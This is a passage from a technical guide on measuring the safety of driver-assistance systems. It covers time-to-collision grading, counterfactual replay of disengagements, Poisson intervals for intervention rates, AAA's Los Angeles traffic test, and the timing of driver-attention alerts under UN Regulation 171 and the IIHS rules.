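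The minimum TTC after the takeover has its own problem, because it also depends on the driver's response. If the driver in the invented event had braked at 4 m/s² immediately, the TTC would never have fallen below 3.0 seconds. The event would have received a milder grade even though the automation had behaved identically. The TTC at the driver's first input is therefore worth recording alongside the minimum over the next five seconds, because it describes the situation that the automation had allowed to develop before the driver responded.

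Thresholds also determine which events are included in a collection of dangerous events. For a separate review, Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers at more than 3 m/s (about 7 mph) for events that met at least one of nine indicators. The indicators included a TTC below two seconds, braking harder than 5 m/s² and straying more than 0.85 meters from the center of the lane. In the 749 cases they reviewed, the most common label was rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, with 323 cases (43 percent). There were also 122 cases on sharp curves and 82 with a sudden cut-in, and a case could have several labels.

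These percentages do not show how common each danger is on the road. The lane-position indicator selected 253 events and the TTC indicator 142, and a different limit for either would change the mix. Four of the nine indicators select roughly the most extreme 2 percent of the recorded events, so they would select "critical" cases even in a fleet that never came close to a crash. Comparing two software versions requires fixed limits, because a percentile limit changes with the data.

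In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, a vehicle that was plainly visible in the video was missing from the log, appeared in it late or did not match the logged data. Such a discrepancy can be a clue to the cause, but Wang and Zhou caution that it does not identify which sensor or program was at fault. It also affects the grade, because a TTC calculated from the log is wrong or missing when the log does not contain the right vehicle.

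TTC to the vehicle ahead measures only the danger of hitting that vehicle. In slides on crash scenarios, NHTSA (2026) counted 157 crashes and near-crashes of Level 2-capable cars in Virginia Tech's data, and in 64 of them the car struck, or nearly struck, the rear of another vehicle. The rest need other measures, such as the time until the car would cross the lane line, which Wang and Zhou use for drifting out of a lane.

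### Replaying the drive without the intervention

An intervention is safety-relevant if a collision or other dangerous event was likely without it, as judged by a stated rule. Applying the rule requires estimating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

A reviewer can estimate this from the video. According to the review in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues counted "tricky situations" in the *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2019). These were situations they judged could have led to damage, injury or death if the driver had not attended to them. They found one for every 9.2 miles driven with Tesla's Autopilot. But "could have" is a loose standard, and a reviewer cannot see what the software was about to do.

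A developer can run the software again. This method is called counterfactual replay, and Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, described how the robotaxi company Waymo does it. They covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board. For each disengagement, the procedure is as follows:

1. The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over, and feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version that was running at the time. The software then drives the simulated car for a few seconds.
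2. The other road users first move exactly as they did in reality. If the simulated car never occupies the same space as any of them, the replay has found no contact.
3. If there is an overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the recorded movement of the road user concerned. The model responds after a delay, by braking or swerving within human limits.
4. If the two still touch, the analysts estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

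The first step uses the old software version because engineers had used the 2019 disengagements to improve later versions. Replaying the same events with newer software would have made the car look better than it was.

The third step is necessary because people react to what a car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that starts slowing for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the replay, the Waymo car slows and the recorded car behind hits it, though a real driver would probably have slowed too.

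More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact and so did not meet this definition of danger. The replays predicted contact after 27 disengagements, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements in all. In two further cases, the vehicle collided after the operator had taken over, and the replay predicted a somewhat worse collision without the operator. Schwall and colleagues rated 16 of these 29 simulated events as unlikely to injure anyone and five as severe enough to set off an airbag.

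The result depends heavily on how other people are assumed to behave. Waymo's model gives a single response to each situation, although real drivers differ in reaction time and may be looking elsewhere. If the driver behind is reading a phone, a replay with a normally attentive driver may wrongly show no contact. In one case, a car was coming toward the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. Schwall and colleagues judged its driver to be impaired or exhausted, so they assumed the driver would not react. In the replay, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. If the model had assumed an alert driver, it might have shown no collision.

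Small differences in the automation's own response can also change the result of a replay. Suppose that in the invented event above, the automation would have started braking 1.5 seconds after the driver took over, when the gap would have been 15 meters and the closing speed still 10 m/s. If the automation braked at 3.5 m/s², the car would stop closing with 0.7 meters to spare, but at 3.0 m/s² it would hit the other car at about 7 mph. A replay that reports only contact or no contact would put these two outcomes in different classes. Repeating the replay with a range of reaction times and braking strengths, and reporting the share of runs that end in contact, would show how uncertain the result is. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that such methods exist but chose a single response for simplicity.

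Nobody can check a replay directly against reality. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that we can never observe how a real drive would have turned out under a different action. Its benchmark for software that predicts driving scenes therefore uses the CARLA simulator, which can run the same traffic twice with the car behaving differently each time. The benchmark can test whether a prediction method works in simulation, but not whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

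Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive" and expect that better models may change some outcomes. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Waymo's software and its models of human behavior are proprietary. Owners of consumer cars and independent researchers usually lack access to such tools and have to rely on TTC, required deceleration and video.

Interventions also need separate labels for danger and fault. In four of the simulated collisions, the Waymo car was signaling and slowing for a right turn when another car tried to pass it on the right. The other driver may well have been at fault, but the operator's intervention still prevented a predicted collision.

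### Disagreement and hindsight

All of these steps need human judgment, and people disagree. Wang and Zhou had 325 clips from ADAS-TO labeled a second time without showing the original labels, and 79.4 percent received the same label. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, for instance because two people who both use one label most of the time will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. Here it was 0.53, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about 56 percent of the clips.

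That is moderate agreement on the fairly easy question of what kind of maneuver the driver was making. Reviewers would probably agree less on whether an intervention was necessary. The research team also did the check internally and did not record who the reviewers were, so the result may not show how well outsiders would agree. If a fifth of the labels are open to dispute, a difference of a few percent between two software versions could come entirely from the labeling. A sensible precaution is to have two people label every serious event independently, have a third settle disagreements, and publish how often the first two disagreed.

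Hindsight is a different problem because it can bias all the reviewers in the same direction. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. A reviewer who has watched a pedestrian stay on the sidewalk may call the operator's braking unnecessary, although the operator could not have known that the pedestrian would stay there. After watching a clip that ends in a near-miss, the same reviewer may conclude that the automation was obviously failing.

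Stopping the video at the driver's first input keeps much of this knowledge from the reviewer. The reviewer grades the danger from what was visible up to that point, then watches the rest and gives a second grade. Including clips without an intervention also helps, because reviewers who know that every clip ends in a takeover will look for a reason for it.

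## Calculating intervention rates and their uncertainty

An intervention rate is the number of interventions that reviewers decide to count, divided by the distance or time driven with the automation on. It is harder to judge how much of the rate could come from chance, a few unusual drives or an easier route than to calculate it.

### Three ways to state a rate

interventions per 1,000 miles = 1,000 × interventions ÷ miles with the automation on

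interventions per hour = interventions ÷ hours with the automation on

miles per intervention = miles with the automation on ÷ interventions

A car with 4 safety-relevant interventions in 2,000 miles and 40 hours averages 2 per 1,000 miles (one per 500 miles), or 0.1 per hour.

A rate per 1,000 miles is useful for comparing software versions on similar roads, and for comparisons with crash statistics, which are also usually per mile. A rate per hour is better for heavy traffic, where a car may meet dozens of merging vehicles in a few miles. It also measures how often the driver has to act.

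Miles per intervention is easy to picture, but it is undefined when there are no interventions, and averaging it gives misleading results. If one car drives 1,000 miles with one intervention and another drives 1,000 miles with ten, the average of 1,000 and 100 is 550 miles per intervention. But together the cars had 11 interventions in 2,000 miles, or one every 182 miles or so. Adding up the interventions and the miles before dividing is safer.

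The intervention rate must use only miles driven with the automation on, because a driver cannot intervene in a system that is off. Suppose the car above covered 10,000 miles in total, 8,000 of them under manual control. Using all 10,000 would give one intervention per 2,500 miles, five times better than the true figure, and the result would improve further if the owner used the system less. Even a rate based only on automated miles is biased, because drivers who switch the automation off before a difficult junction remove the hardest miles from the record.

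### How much a count can vary by chance

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that an event is equally likely on every mile and that events do not influence each other. If the true rate is λ per mile, the probability of exactly n events in M miles is

P(n) = e^(−λM) × (λM)^n ÷ n!

Here λM is the expected number of events. If the true rate is one intervention per 500 miles, the expected number in 2,000 miles is 4. But the same car with the same software would have two or fewer interventions in 24 percent of 2,000-mile tests, and seven or more in 11 percent.

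The true rate is unknown, so we look for the rates compatible with the observed count. For a count of 4, the upper limit is an expected count of 10.24, at which the probability of 4 or fewer events is 2.5 percent. The lower limit is 1.09, at which the probability of 4 or more is also 2.5 percent. Dividing these limits by 2,000 miles gives a 95 percent interval from one intervention per 195 miles to one per 1,835 miles. If the model holds, at least 95 percent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

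| Interventions counted | Lower limit of expected number | Upper limit of expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 10.24 |
| 12 | 6.2 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 30.9 |
| 100 | 81.4 | 121.6 |

A spreadsheet can calculate the limits for any other count n. The lower limit is half the 2.5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2n + 2 degrees of freedom.

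A common shortcut for the interval is the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For 4 interventions this gives 0.08 to 7.92, or one per 25,000 miles to one per 253, which is much too favorable to the car. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock use the shortcut where they expect more than 30 events and refer readers to the exact interval for smaller numbers.

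### When there are no events

A log without interventions does not show that the rate is zero. The probability of no events in M miles is e^(−λM), which falls to 5 percent when λM is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3 divided by the miles driven. (The table has 3.7 in its top row because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5 percent at the upper end.)

A developer needs about 300,000 miles without a safety-relevant intervention to show that such interventions occur less than once per 100,000 miles. If one occurs, the developer needs about 474,000 miles in total.

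Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths. In 2013, US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the most favorable case, since it assumes nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a rate to within 20 percent and to show that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers.

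| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the 11 billion miles in the last row, a fleet that is 20 percent safer than human drivers would have an 80 percent chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50 percent. Even 11 billion is optimistic, because the calculation treats the human death rate as exactly known. That rate changes over time, and had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety before a car goes on sale, and that developers also need simulation and other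 methods.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an SAE International paper, objects that the RAND calculation and similar ones rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This is a good reason to use exact intervals, but it hardly affects the figure of 5 billion miles, because about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance. It does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which was calculated without the normal distribution.

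A larger fleet would take fewer years but need the same number of miles. Interventions are more common, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. Measuring any rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events. A test fleet with ten interventions per 1,000 miles would record that many in 9,600 miles. If we count only safety-relevant interventions, at one per 500 miles, the fleet would need 48,000 miles.

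However, this precision applies only to the intervention rate. Inferring a death rate from it requires knowing how many interventions correspond to one death, and that ratio can change with the software. For example, an update might halve the number of corrections for drifting in the lane but not fix a rare failure to brake for stopped trucks. The intervention rate would fall sharply while the risk of a fatal crash stayed almost the same.

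### Comparing two software versions

If an old version of the software needed 20 interventions in 1,000 miles and a new version needed 12, the rate has fallen by 40 percent.

Because the mileage is the same, each of the 32 interventions would be equally likely to come from either version if the two were equally good. The result can therefore be tested like 32 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, would occur about 21.5 percent of the time. This two-sided p-value means that chance could easily explain the fall. If the mileages differ, each version's share of the total miles replaces the probability of one half.

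A p-value of 0.2 does not show that the versions are equal. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 73 percent to a rise of about 29 percent, so the new version could be much better or somewhat worse.

If the true rates are 20 and 12 interventions per 1,000 miles, each version needs about 3,900 miles for an 80 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05. For safety-relevant interventions at a tenth of those rates, each needs about 39,000 miles. Fixing the mileage in advance is best, because a developer who checks the result every day and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 will too often find an improvement that isn't there.

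Even a fall too large to be chance is not necessarily an improvement in the software, because less watchful drivers also intervene less.

### Drivers, drives and clusters

Interventions often come in clusters, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. A car may fail at the same roadworks on every lap, or a nervous driver may brake at every merge. Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset averages 45 disengagements per driver and six per drive, so it contains much less information than the same number of unrelated events would. Wang and Zhou tested their model of driver behavior on different drivers from those used to fit it, so that it could not do well just by learning a particular driver's habits.

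When counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, statisticians call them over-dispersed. To check for this, one compares the counts from separate drives:

dispersion = sum of [(count − expected count)² ÷ expected count] ÷ (number of drives − 1)

The expected count for each drive is the overall rate times the miles of that drive. A dispersion near 1 fits the Poisson model.

Suppose the old version's 1,000 miles consisted of ten drives of 100 miles, with 7, 7, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 interventions. The expected count is 2 per drive and the dispersion is 36 ÷ 9 = 4. The usual correction, called quasi-Poisson, multiplies the margin of error by the square root of the dispersion, which is 2 here. With the rough shortcut, the interval for the rate widens from 11–29 interventions per 1,000 miles to 2–38. If the new version's counts were equally uneven, the p-value for the comparison would rise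 from about 0.2 to about 0.5.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend this correction for over-dispersed field records. A frailty model is more detailed and gives each vehicle its own hidden multiplier on the common rate. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses one to model disengagements of test vehicles in California.

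Neither method can make up for a lack of drivers. If one person drove all ten trips, the log contains no information about how much drivers differ, however many miles it covers. For a claim about drivers in general, the dispersion has to be estimated from counts per driver, so 20 drivers with 500 miles each are more useful than two drivers with 5,000 miles each.

### What a software update does to earlier miles

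Developers often add up miles from several software versions, because a larger total gives a narrower interval. Pan and colleagues treat a software change as a repair, after which the earlier evidence may no longer be valid and the affected parts need new tests.

Suppose a fleet has driven 300,000 miles without a safety-relevant intervention, 100,000 on each of three successive versions. If all three versions had the same intervention rate, the upper bound on that rate would be one intervention per 100,000 miles. Without that assumption, only the last 100,000 miles can be used for the current version, and the upper bound is one per 33,000 miles.

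Pooling data from different software versions is reasonable when the change between them cannot affect driving, such as a new color on the display. If the change alters perception, planning or control, the developer should calculate a separate rate for each version. Cars in a fleet often receive an update on different days, so the log has to record the version along with the miles.

If the software is updated very often, no single version may accumulate enough miles for a reliable estimate. An alternative is to model a rate that changes over time. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how Min and colleagues did this for disengagements of test vehicles from Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox. In their model, the expected number of events for a vehicle on a given day is that day's baseline rate multiplied by the miles the vehicle drove. The baseline follows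 a smooth curve fitted to the data, which can show gradual improvement but may blur a sudden deterioration after a bad update.

### How the route mix can reverse a comparison

Drivers usually intervene more often per mile on city streets than on highways, so a version can appear better simply because it drove more on highways. The invented figures below split the same 20 and 12 interventions by road type.

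| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 2 in 400 miles (5.0 per 1,000) | 5 in 800 miles (6.3 per 1,000) |
| City | 18 in 600 miles (30 per 1,000) | 7 in 200 miles (35 per 1,000) |
| Total | 20 in 1,000 miles | 12 in 1,000 miles |

The new version has a higher rate than the old version on both types of road, yet its overall rate is 40 percent lower because it drove 80 percent of its miles on highways, compared with 40 percent for the old version. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

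To adjust for the difference, one applies each version's rates to the same mix of roads:

adjusted rate = highway share × highway rate + city share × city rate

With the old version's mix of 40 percent highway and 60 percent city driving, the new version would have 0.4 × 6.25 + 0.6 × 35 = 23.5 interventions per 1,000 miles, compared with 20 for the old version.

The adjustment also increases the uncertainty. City driving makes up 60 percent of the chosen mix, but the new version's city rate is based on only seven interventions in 200 miles. Its adjusted rate has a margin of error of roughly ±16 interventions per 1,000 miles, which is too large to conclude that the new version is worse, but the apparent 40 percent fall is not evidence of improvement either.

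Road type is rarely the only difference between the miles driven with each version. Traffic, weather, darkness and roadworks can distort a comparison in the same way, but splitting the miles by all these factors soon leaves too few in each group. Driving both versions over the same routes at the same times avoids much of the problem.

### AAA's traffic test in Los Angeles

AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) used this approach to compare five 2024 model-year vehicles with Level 2 systems in heavy traffic. The Ford F-150 and Lexus RX 450h+ had hands-off systems, and the Honda Accord, Mazda CX-30 and Volkswagen Atlas had hands-on ones.

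The test took place over five weekdays in October 2024 on highways around Los Angeles, including the 10, 101, 110 and 405. The cars drove the same routes at the same time, normally in the third lane from the left, with at least one other vehicle between them. Six drivers rotated through all the cars, so a cautious driver could not affect only one model's result.

The drivers pressed a button whenever they thought the system handled a situation abnormally or unsafely, or when its speed control or lane centering switched off. AAA called these "notable events" and counted one as an intervention if the driver also braked, accelerated or steered. Staff then reviewed the recordings, using pedal sensors to check whether the driver had pressed the pedals.

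The cars covered 1,708.2 miles in 80.9 hours, with 533 notable events and 451 interventions. AAA does not give uncertainty intervals. The intervals in the table come from applying the exact Poisson method to AAA's counts, and are too narrow if the interventions were clustered.

| Car | System | Notable events | Interventions | Minutes per intervention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus RX 450h+ | Hands-off | 44 | 37 | 26 (19–37) |
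| Ford F-150 | Hands-off | 52 | 44 | 22 (16–30) |
| Volkswagen Atlas | Hands-on | 100 | 80 | 12 (10–15) |
| Honda Accord | Hands-on | 119 | 111 | 8.8 (7.3–10.7) |
| Mazda CX-30 | Hands-on | 218 | 179 | 5.5 (4.7–6.4) |
| All five | | 533 | 451 | 10.8 (9.8–11.8) |

In AAA's report, drivers intervened every 10.8 minutes on average. The headline of AAA's press release, *Active Driving Assistance* (2025), was that they intervene "roughly every 9 minutes", but the report's figure of 9.1 minutes is the average time between notable events, including the 82 in which the driver let the system carry on.

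Not all of these interventions were responses to danger. The largest group, 179, followed a poor response to another vehicle cutting in, and 110 followed poor lane centering. In another 71, the car had stopped in traffic and did not start moving again by itself. Without those 71, the average is one intervention every 12.8 minutes.

The denominator is close to the ideal. AAA counted only driving on the test routes, so the calculation included 337.8 of the 452 miles on the Ford's odometer. The drivers were supposed to keep the automation on throughout, but AAA divided by all the time on the route, including any time after the system had switched off, which probably makes the rates slightly too low.

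Drivers of the hands-on cars had to intervene three times as often as drivers of the hands-off cars, once every 7.9 minutes compared with once every 23.8. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between these cars. The gap is much weaker evidence about hands-on and hands-off systems in general, because there were only three hands-on models and two hands-off models. The Mazda alone accounts for nearly half of the hands-on interventions. Chance could easily produce the difference between the Ford's 44 interventions and the Lexus's 37.

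The counting rule also favors the hands-off cars. These cars issued 126 requests for the driver to put their hands back on the wheel. AAA excluded the requests because speed control and lane centering kept working and the hands-on cars have no equivalent, which is reasonable for a count of interventions. But if AAA had counted them as notable events, the hands-off cars would have had a notable event every 8.7 minutes, close to the hands-on cars' rate of one every 6.7 minutes.

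The following-distance settings also differed slightly. AAA set four cars to their shortest distance, because longer gaps had encouraged other drivers to cut in during trial runs, but set the Lexus to its second-shortest. A longer gap gives the system more room to respond but may also invite more cut-ins, so the effect on the Lexus's intervention rate is unclear. The results for the other cars may not apply to owners who choose a longer gap.

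Comparisons with earlier results depend on whether events are counted per mile or per hour. In AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), five other cars had a notable event about once every 8 miles, compared with once every 3.2 miles in Los Angeles. However, the Los Angeles cars averaged only 21 mph, while the earlier test was mostly at highway speeds. If the earlier cars averaged 55 mph, they had an event roughly every eight and a half minutes, almost the same as the 9.1 minutes in Los Angeles. The cars, the traffic and the rules for counting events also changed between the tests, so we can't tell from either rate whether the technology improved.

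## Measuring time since the last driver interaction

Time since the last driver interaction measures the gaps between interventions, which an intervention rate does not show. Seven interventions in six minutes could come about 50 seconds apart, or six could come in the first minute and the seventh five minutes later. The rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the driver left the controls alone for most of the trip.

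Its clock starts at zero when the driver switches the automation on, and every counted interaction resets it:

time since last interaction = current time − time of the latest counted interaction

Time since the last driver interaction is measured only while the automation is on, because someone driving manually uses the controls constantly. An interaction need not be an intervention. Resting a hand on the wheel or looking up at the road does not change what the automation is doing, but either may still count as an interaction, depending on the definition, because it is a sign of supervision.

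### What returns the clock to zero

In this invented example, a driver switches on a hands-free system and has been using it for exactly ten minutes.

| What counts as an interaction | Latest one (min:s) | Clock at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal | 2:00, speeds up to pass a truck | 480 s |
| Twisting the wheel | 5:00, nudges the car away from a barrier | 300 s |
| Touching the wheel | 6:30, takes a resting hand off the rim | 210 s |
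| Pressing a button | 8:00, changes the following distance | 120 s |
| Answering an alert | 9:00, looks up after a chime | 60 s |
| Looking at the road | 9:58, looks down at the screen | 2 s |

The measured time since the last driver interaction can be anywhere from two seconds to eight minutes for the same driver at the same moment, depending on which actions reset the clock. A published figure therefore means little without a list of those actions.

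Pedal and button presses are usually brief, but a driver can hold the wheel or watch the road for minutes. The clock should stay at zero during that time and start when the driver lets go or looks away. An analyst who resets the clock only when the driver first touches the wheel will record ten minutes of holding it as ten minutes without an interaction.

Responses to alerts need separate treatment because the car prompts them. In the hands-required mode of BlueCruise, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without steering input. If a driver always responds within two seconds and those responses count as interactions, the time since the last interaction will never exceed 17 seconds, even if the driver never touches the wheel unprompted. A manufacturer could improve the figure by sounding the alert sooner. On one recorded BlueCruise drive that the NTSB examined, the car twice displayed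 a message to keep hands on the wheel as it left hands-free mode, and the driver applied torque within two seconds each time. The timing of those inputs depended on when the car changed mode, so they are poor evidence of how closely the driver was supervising.

The safest approach is to store each kind of interaction with its own timestamp and to mark interactions that followed an alert. An analyst can then calculate the time since the last interaction under several rules, including one that counts only unprompted interactions.

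### Torque, touch and hands-free driving

Cars detect hands on the wheel either with the torque sensor or with a capacitive sensor in the rim, which responds to the electrical effect of a touch.

On a straight road, a light grip may produce almost no torque, so a timer reset by steering torque can keep running even though the driver is holding the wheel. A touch sensor avoids this error but cannot distinguish steering from resting a finger on the rim, and neither type of sensor detects where the driver is looking.

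Drivers can also defeat a torque sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers, includes a test for this. The tester straps an ankle weight of up to five pounds to one side of the wheel, then holds a smartphone-sized foam block in both hands. To pass, the car must issue an alert within 15 seconds. Even one pound at the side of an ordinary wheel produces about 0.8 newton-meters, four times the threshold that George and colleagues used in their simulator. A system that resets its clock whenever torque exceeds a low threshold would therefore count the weight as a driver interaction. A more careful design could check whether the torque varies, since a weight on a straight road produces nearly constant torque and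 a hand usually does not.

Both sensors lose most of their usefulness in hands-free driving. BlueCruise requires torque when the driver activates hands-free mode, but none afterwards. A torque or touch clock can therefore run for half an hour whether the driver is attentive or asleep. Differences in torque clocks between hands-free and hands-on driving mostly reflect what each mode requires of the driver.

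The sensors also can't detect what the hands are doing when they are off the wheel. A driver with both hands free can grab the wheel sooner than one who is holding a phone and a coffee. IIHS therefore repeats the foam-block test without the weight, and applies it to hands-free systems too. In a hands-free car, a wheel sensor alone could pass that test only by also alerting drivers whose hands are empty and ready. Avoiding those needless alerts would probably require a camera that can see the hands.

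### Intervals and elapsed time

The interaction interval is the full time between one interaction and the next. The elapsed time is the time from the last interaction to a given moment before the next one. The two are easy to confuse, but they have different averages.

Suppose a driver's log contains six intervals of 10 seconds and one of 300 seconds. The mean interval is 360 ÷ 7, or about 51 seconds. But the long interval takes up 300 of the 360 seconds, so a moment chosen at random has an 83 percent chance of falling within it.

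To find the average reading of the clock, consider a single interval of x seconds. The clock rises steadily from 0 to x, so its average reading is x ÷ 2, and it keeps that average for x seconds. The interval therefore contributes x² ÷ 2 to the total. Adding up all the intervals and dividing by the total time gives

average elapsed time = sum of squared intervals ÷ (2 × sum of intervals)

For this log, the squared intervals add up to 6 × 10² + 300² = 90,600. Dividing by 2 × 360 gives 126 seconds, nearly two and a half times the mean interval.

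The same seven interactions at equal intervals of 51.4 seconds would give an average elapsed time of only 26 seconds. An equivalent form of the formula shows why:

average elapsed time = (mean interval ÷ 2) × (1 + CV²)

Here CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. When all intervals are equal, CV is zero and the average elapsed time is half the mean interval. If interactions occur at random, as in the Poisson model, CV is 1 and the average elapsed time equals the mean interval. In the example, CV is almost 2 because one interval is much longer than the others.

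Both averages are correct, but the average elapsed time is usually the one that matters for safety. It describes how long it has typically been since the driver's last interaction when a hazard appears, provided that hazards are equally likely at any moment. The mean interval describes how often the driver interacts with the vehicle.

An analyst with ten clock readings a second can average them and get practically the same result as the formula. To combine several drives, the analyst totals the squared intervals and the intervals separately across all drives before dividing, as with miles per intervention.

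### Intervals that end early

Some intervals end before the next driver interaction because the system switches itself off or the recording stops. Statisticians call these intervals censored. If the driver ends the automation by braking, the interval is complete, because braking is an interaction.

Censored intervals go into the formula for the average elapsed time like any others, because the clock did rise from zero to the point where each interval ended. The result describes the recorded time and requires no assumption about what the driver would have done next.

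Intervals cut off by the end of a recording make it harder to estimate how long drivers usually go between interactions. In an invented set of five intervals of 20, 40, 60, 100 and 200 seconds, the recording stopped during the 60-second and 200-second ones. If those two are left out, none of the remaining three exceeds 100 seconds. If they are treated as complete, one of the five, or 20 percent, does.

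The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each interval for as long as it was under observation:

1. All five intervals reach 20 seconds, and one ends there, so an estimated 4/5 of intervals are longer than 20 seconds.
2. Four reach 40 seconds and one ends, so the estimate becomes 4/5 × 3/4 = 60 percent.
3. The 60-second interval leaves the calculation without counting as an end.
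4. Two reach 100 seconds and one ends, so the estimate becomes 60 percent × 1/2 = 30 percent.

The estimated share of intervals longer than 100 seconds is therefore 30 percent, compared with 20 percent or zero from the two simpler approaches. The estimate is very uncertain with so few intervals, but the simpler approaches typically underestimate this share, because a long interval is more likely than a short one to still be running when a recording stops.

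The method assumes that the reason for the cut-off is unrelated to how long the driver would have waited before interacting again. This assumption is reasonable when a recorder stops at a fixed time. It fails when the system switches off because the driver has ignored its alerts, since those intervals come from the least responsive drivers. Such intervals should be reported separately, with the number of alerts the driver ignored.

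A recording may also begin when the automation is already on. The analyst then does not know when the last interaction took place, and starting the clock at zero understates the elapsed time until the next interaction. It's better to discard the part of the recording before the first interaction and to state how much time this removes.

### Percentiles and the share of time above a limit

An average can hide a single long lapse. Suppose that, over an hour, one driver touches the controls every minute, and another touches them every 10 seconds except for one stretch of 429 seconds, or just over seven minutes. The average elapsed time is 30 seconds for both drivers.

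The 95th percentile, the reading that the clock stays below for 95 percent of the time, shows the difference between the two drivers. It is 57 seconds for the first driver and 249 seconds for the second. The second driver's median is only about six seconds, so it does not reflect the long gap.

The share of time above a limit L is easier to explain to people who do not use statistics. Each interval longer than L spends its length minus L above the limit, so

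share of time above L = sum of (interval − L) for intervals longer than L ÷ sum of all intervals

With a limit of 60 seconds, the share is zero for the first driver and (429 − 60) ÷ 3,600 = 10 percent for the second.

The analyst should choose the limit before looking at the data, because a limit chosen afterwards can make almost any driver or car look good. The limit must also suit the reset rule. Going 60 seconds without pressing a pedal is normal on an open highway, but going that long without looking at the road is extremely dangerous. If the car issues an alert at 15 seconds and the driver's response resets the clock, a 60-second limit will detect only drivers who ignored the alert for at least 45 seconds.

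### The clock as a live safeguard

During a drive, a car can also track the time since the last driver interaction and alert the driver when that time passes a limit. If the driver doesn't respond, the alerts become stronger, and eventually the car slows down.

BlueCruise does this with the driver's gaze. After the driver has looked away for five seconds, it displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, it displays only the warning at first and adds the chime three seconds later. It then gives a continuous sound and a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel. If the driver still does not look up, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

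UN Regulation 171 sets limits for such sequences in countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. It covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". The original text, published on EUR-Lex, sets separate time limits for the driver's hands and eyes. IIHS tests both together, with the driver looking down at the center of the steering wheel and holding the foam block in both hands. The table gives the latest time at which each step may begin, in seconds after the driver looks away or lets go.

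| Step | UN 171, eyes away | UN 171, hands off | IIHS, "good" | IIHS, "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 5 | 5 (10 if watching the road) | 10 | 15 |
| Stronger alert | 8 | 15 (20) | 20 | 30 |
| Slowing | 18 | 25 (30) | 35 | 35 |

For the eyes, the UN text also requires an intermediate step within 13 seconds, in which the car tells the driver to take over the steering immediately. The UN limits apply above 10 km/h (6 mph). In the IIHS columns, the first alert must use two senses, such as sight and hearing, and the car may start slowing instead of giving the stronger alert. IIHS rates the slowing in a separate category, where a "good" result also requires the car to call for help and block the automation for the rest of the drive. IIHS runs the test three times and scores the worst result.

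Going by the times in the table, a car that only just met the UN limits for the driver's eyes would also meet all three IIHS limits for a "good" rating. However, the UN limits start when the system judges the driver to be disengaged, so slow detection could add to those times. A car must also meet the UN regulation to be approved, whereas a car with a poor IIHS rating can still be sold.

A car can travel a long way within even the strictest of these limits. At 70 mph, it covers about 500 feet in five seconds. It would travel a third of a mile before the UN text required it to slow down because the driver was looking away, and two-thirds of a mile before it reached the IIHS limit. These timers can stop a car whose driver has fallen asleep, but they are too slow to help when a stopped vehicle is a few seconds ahead.

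The two schemes also differ on when the car must lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip. The UN text requires this no later than the second time the driver's inattention triggers the slowing response. IIHS expects it after the first slowdown, although the car must keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver has taken over.

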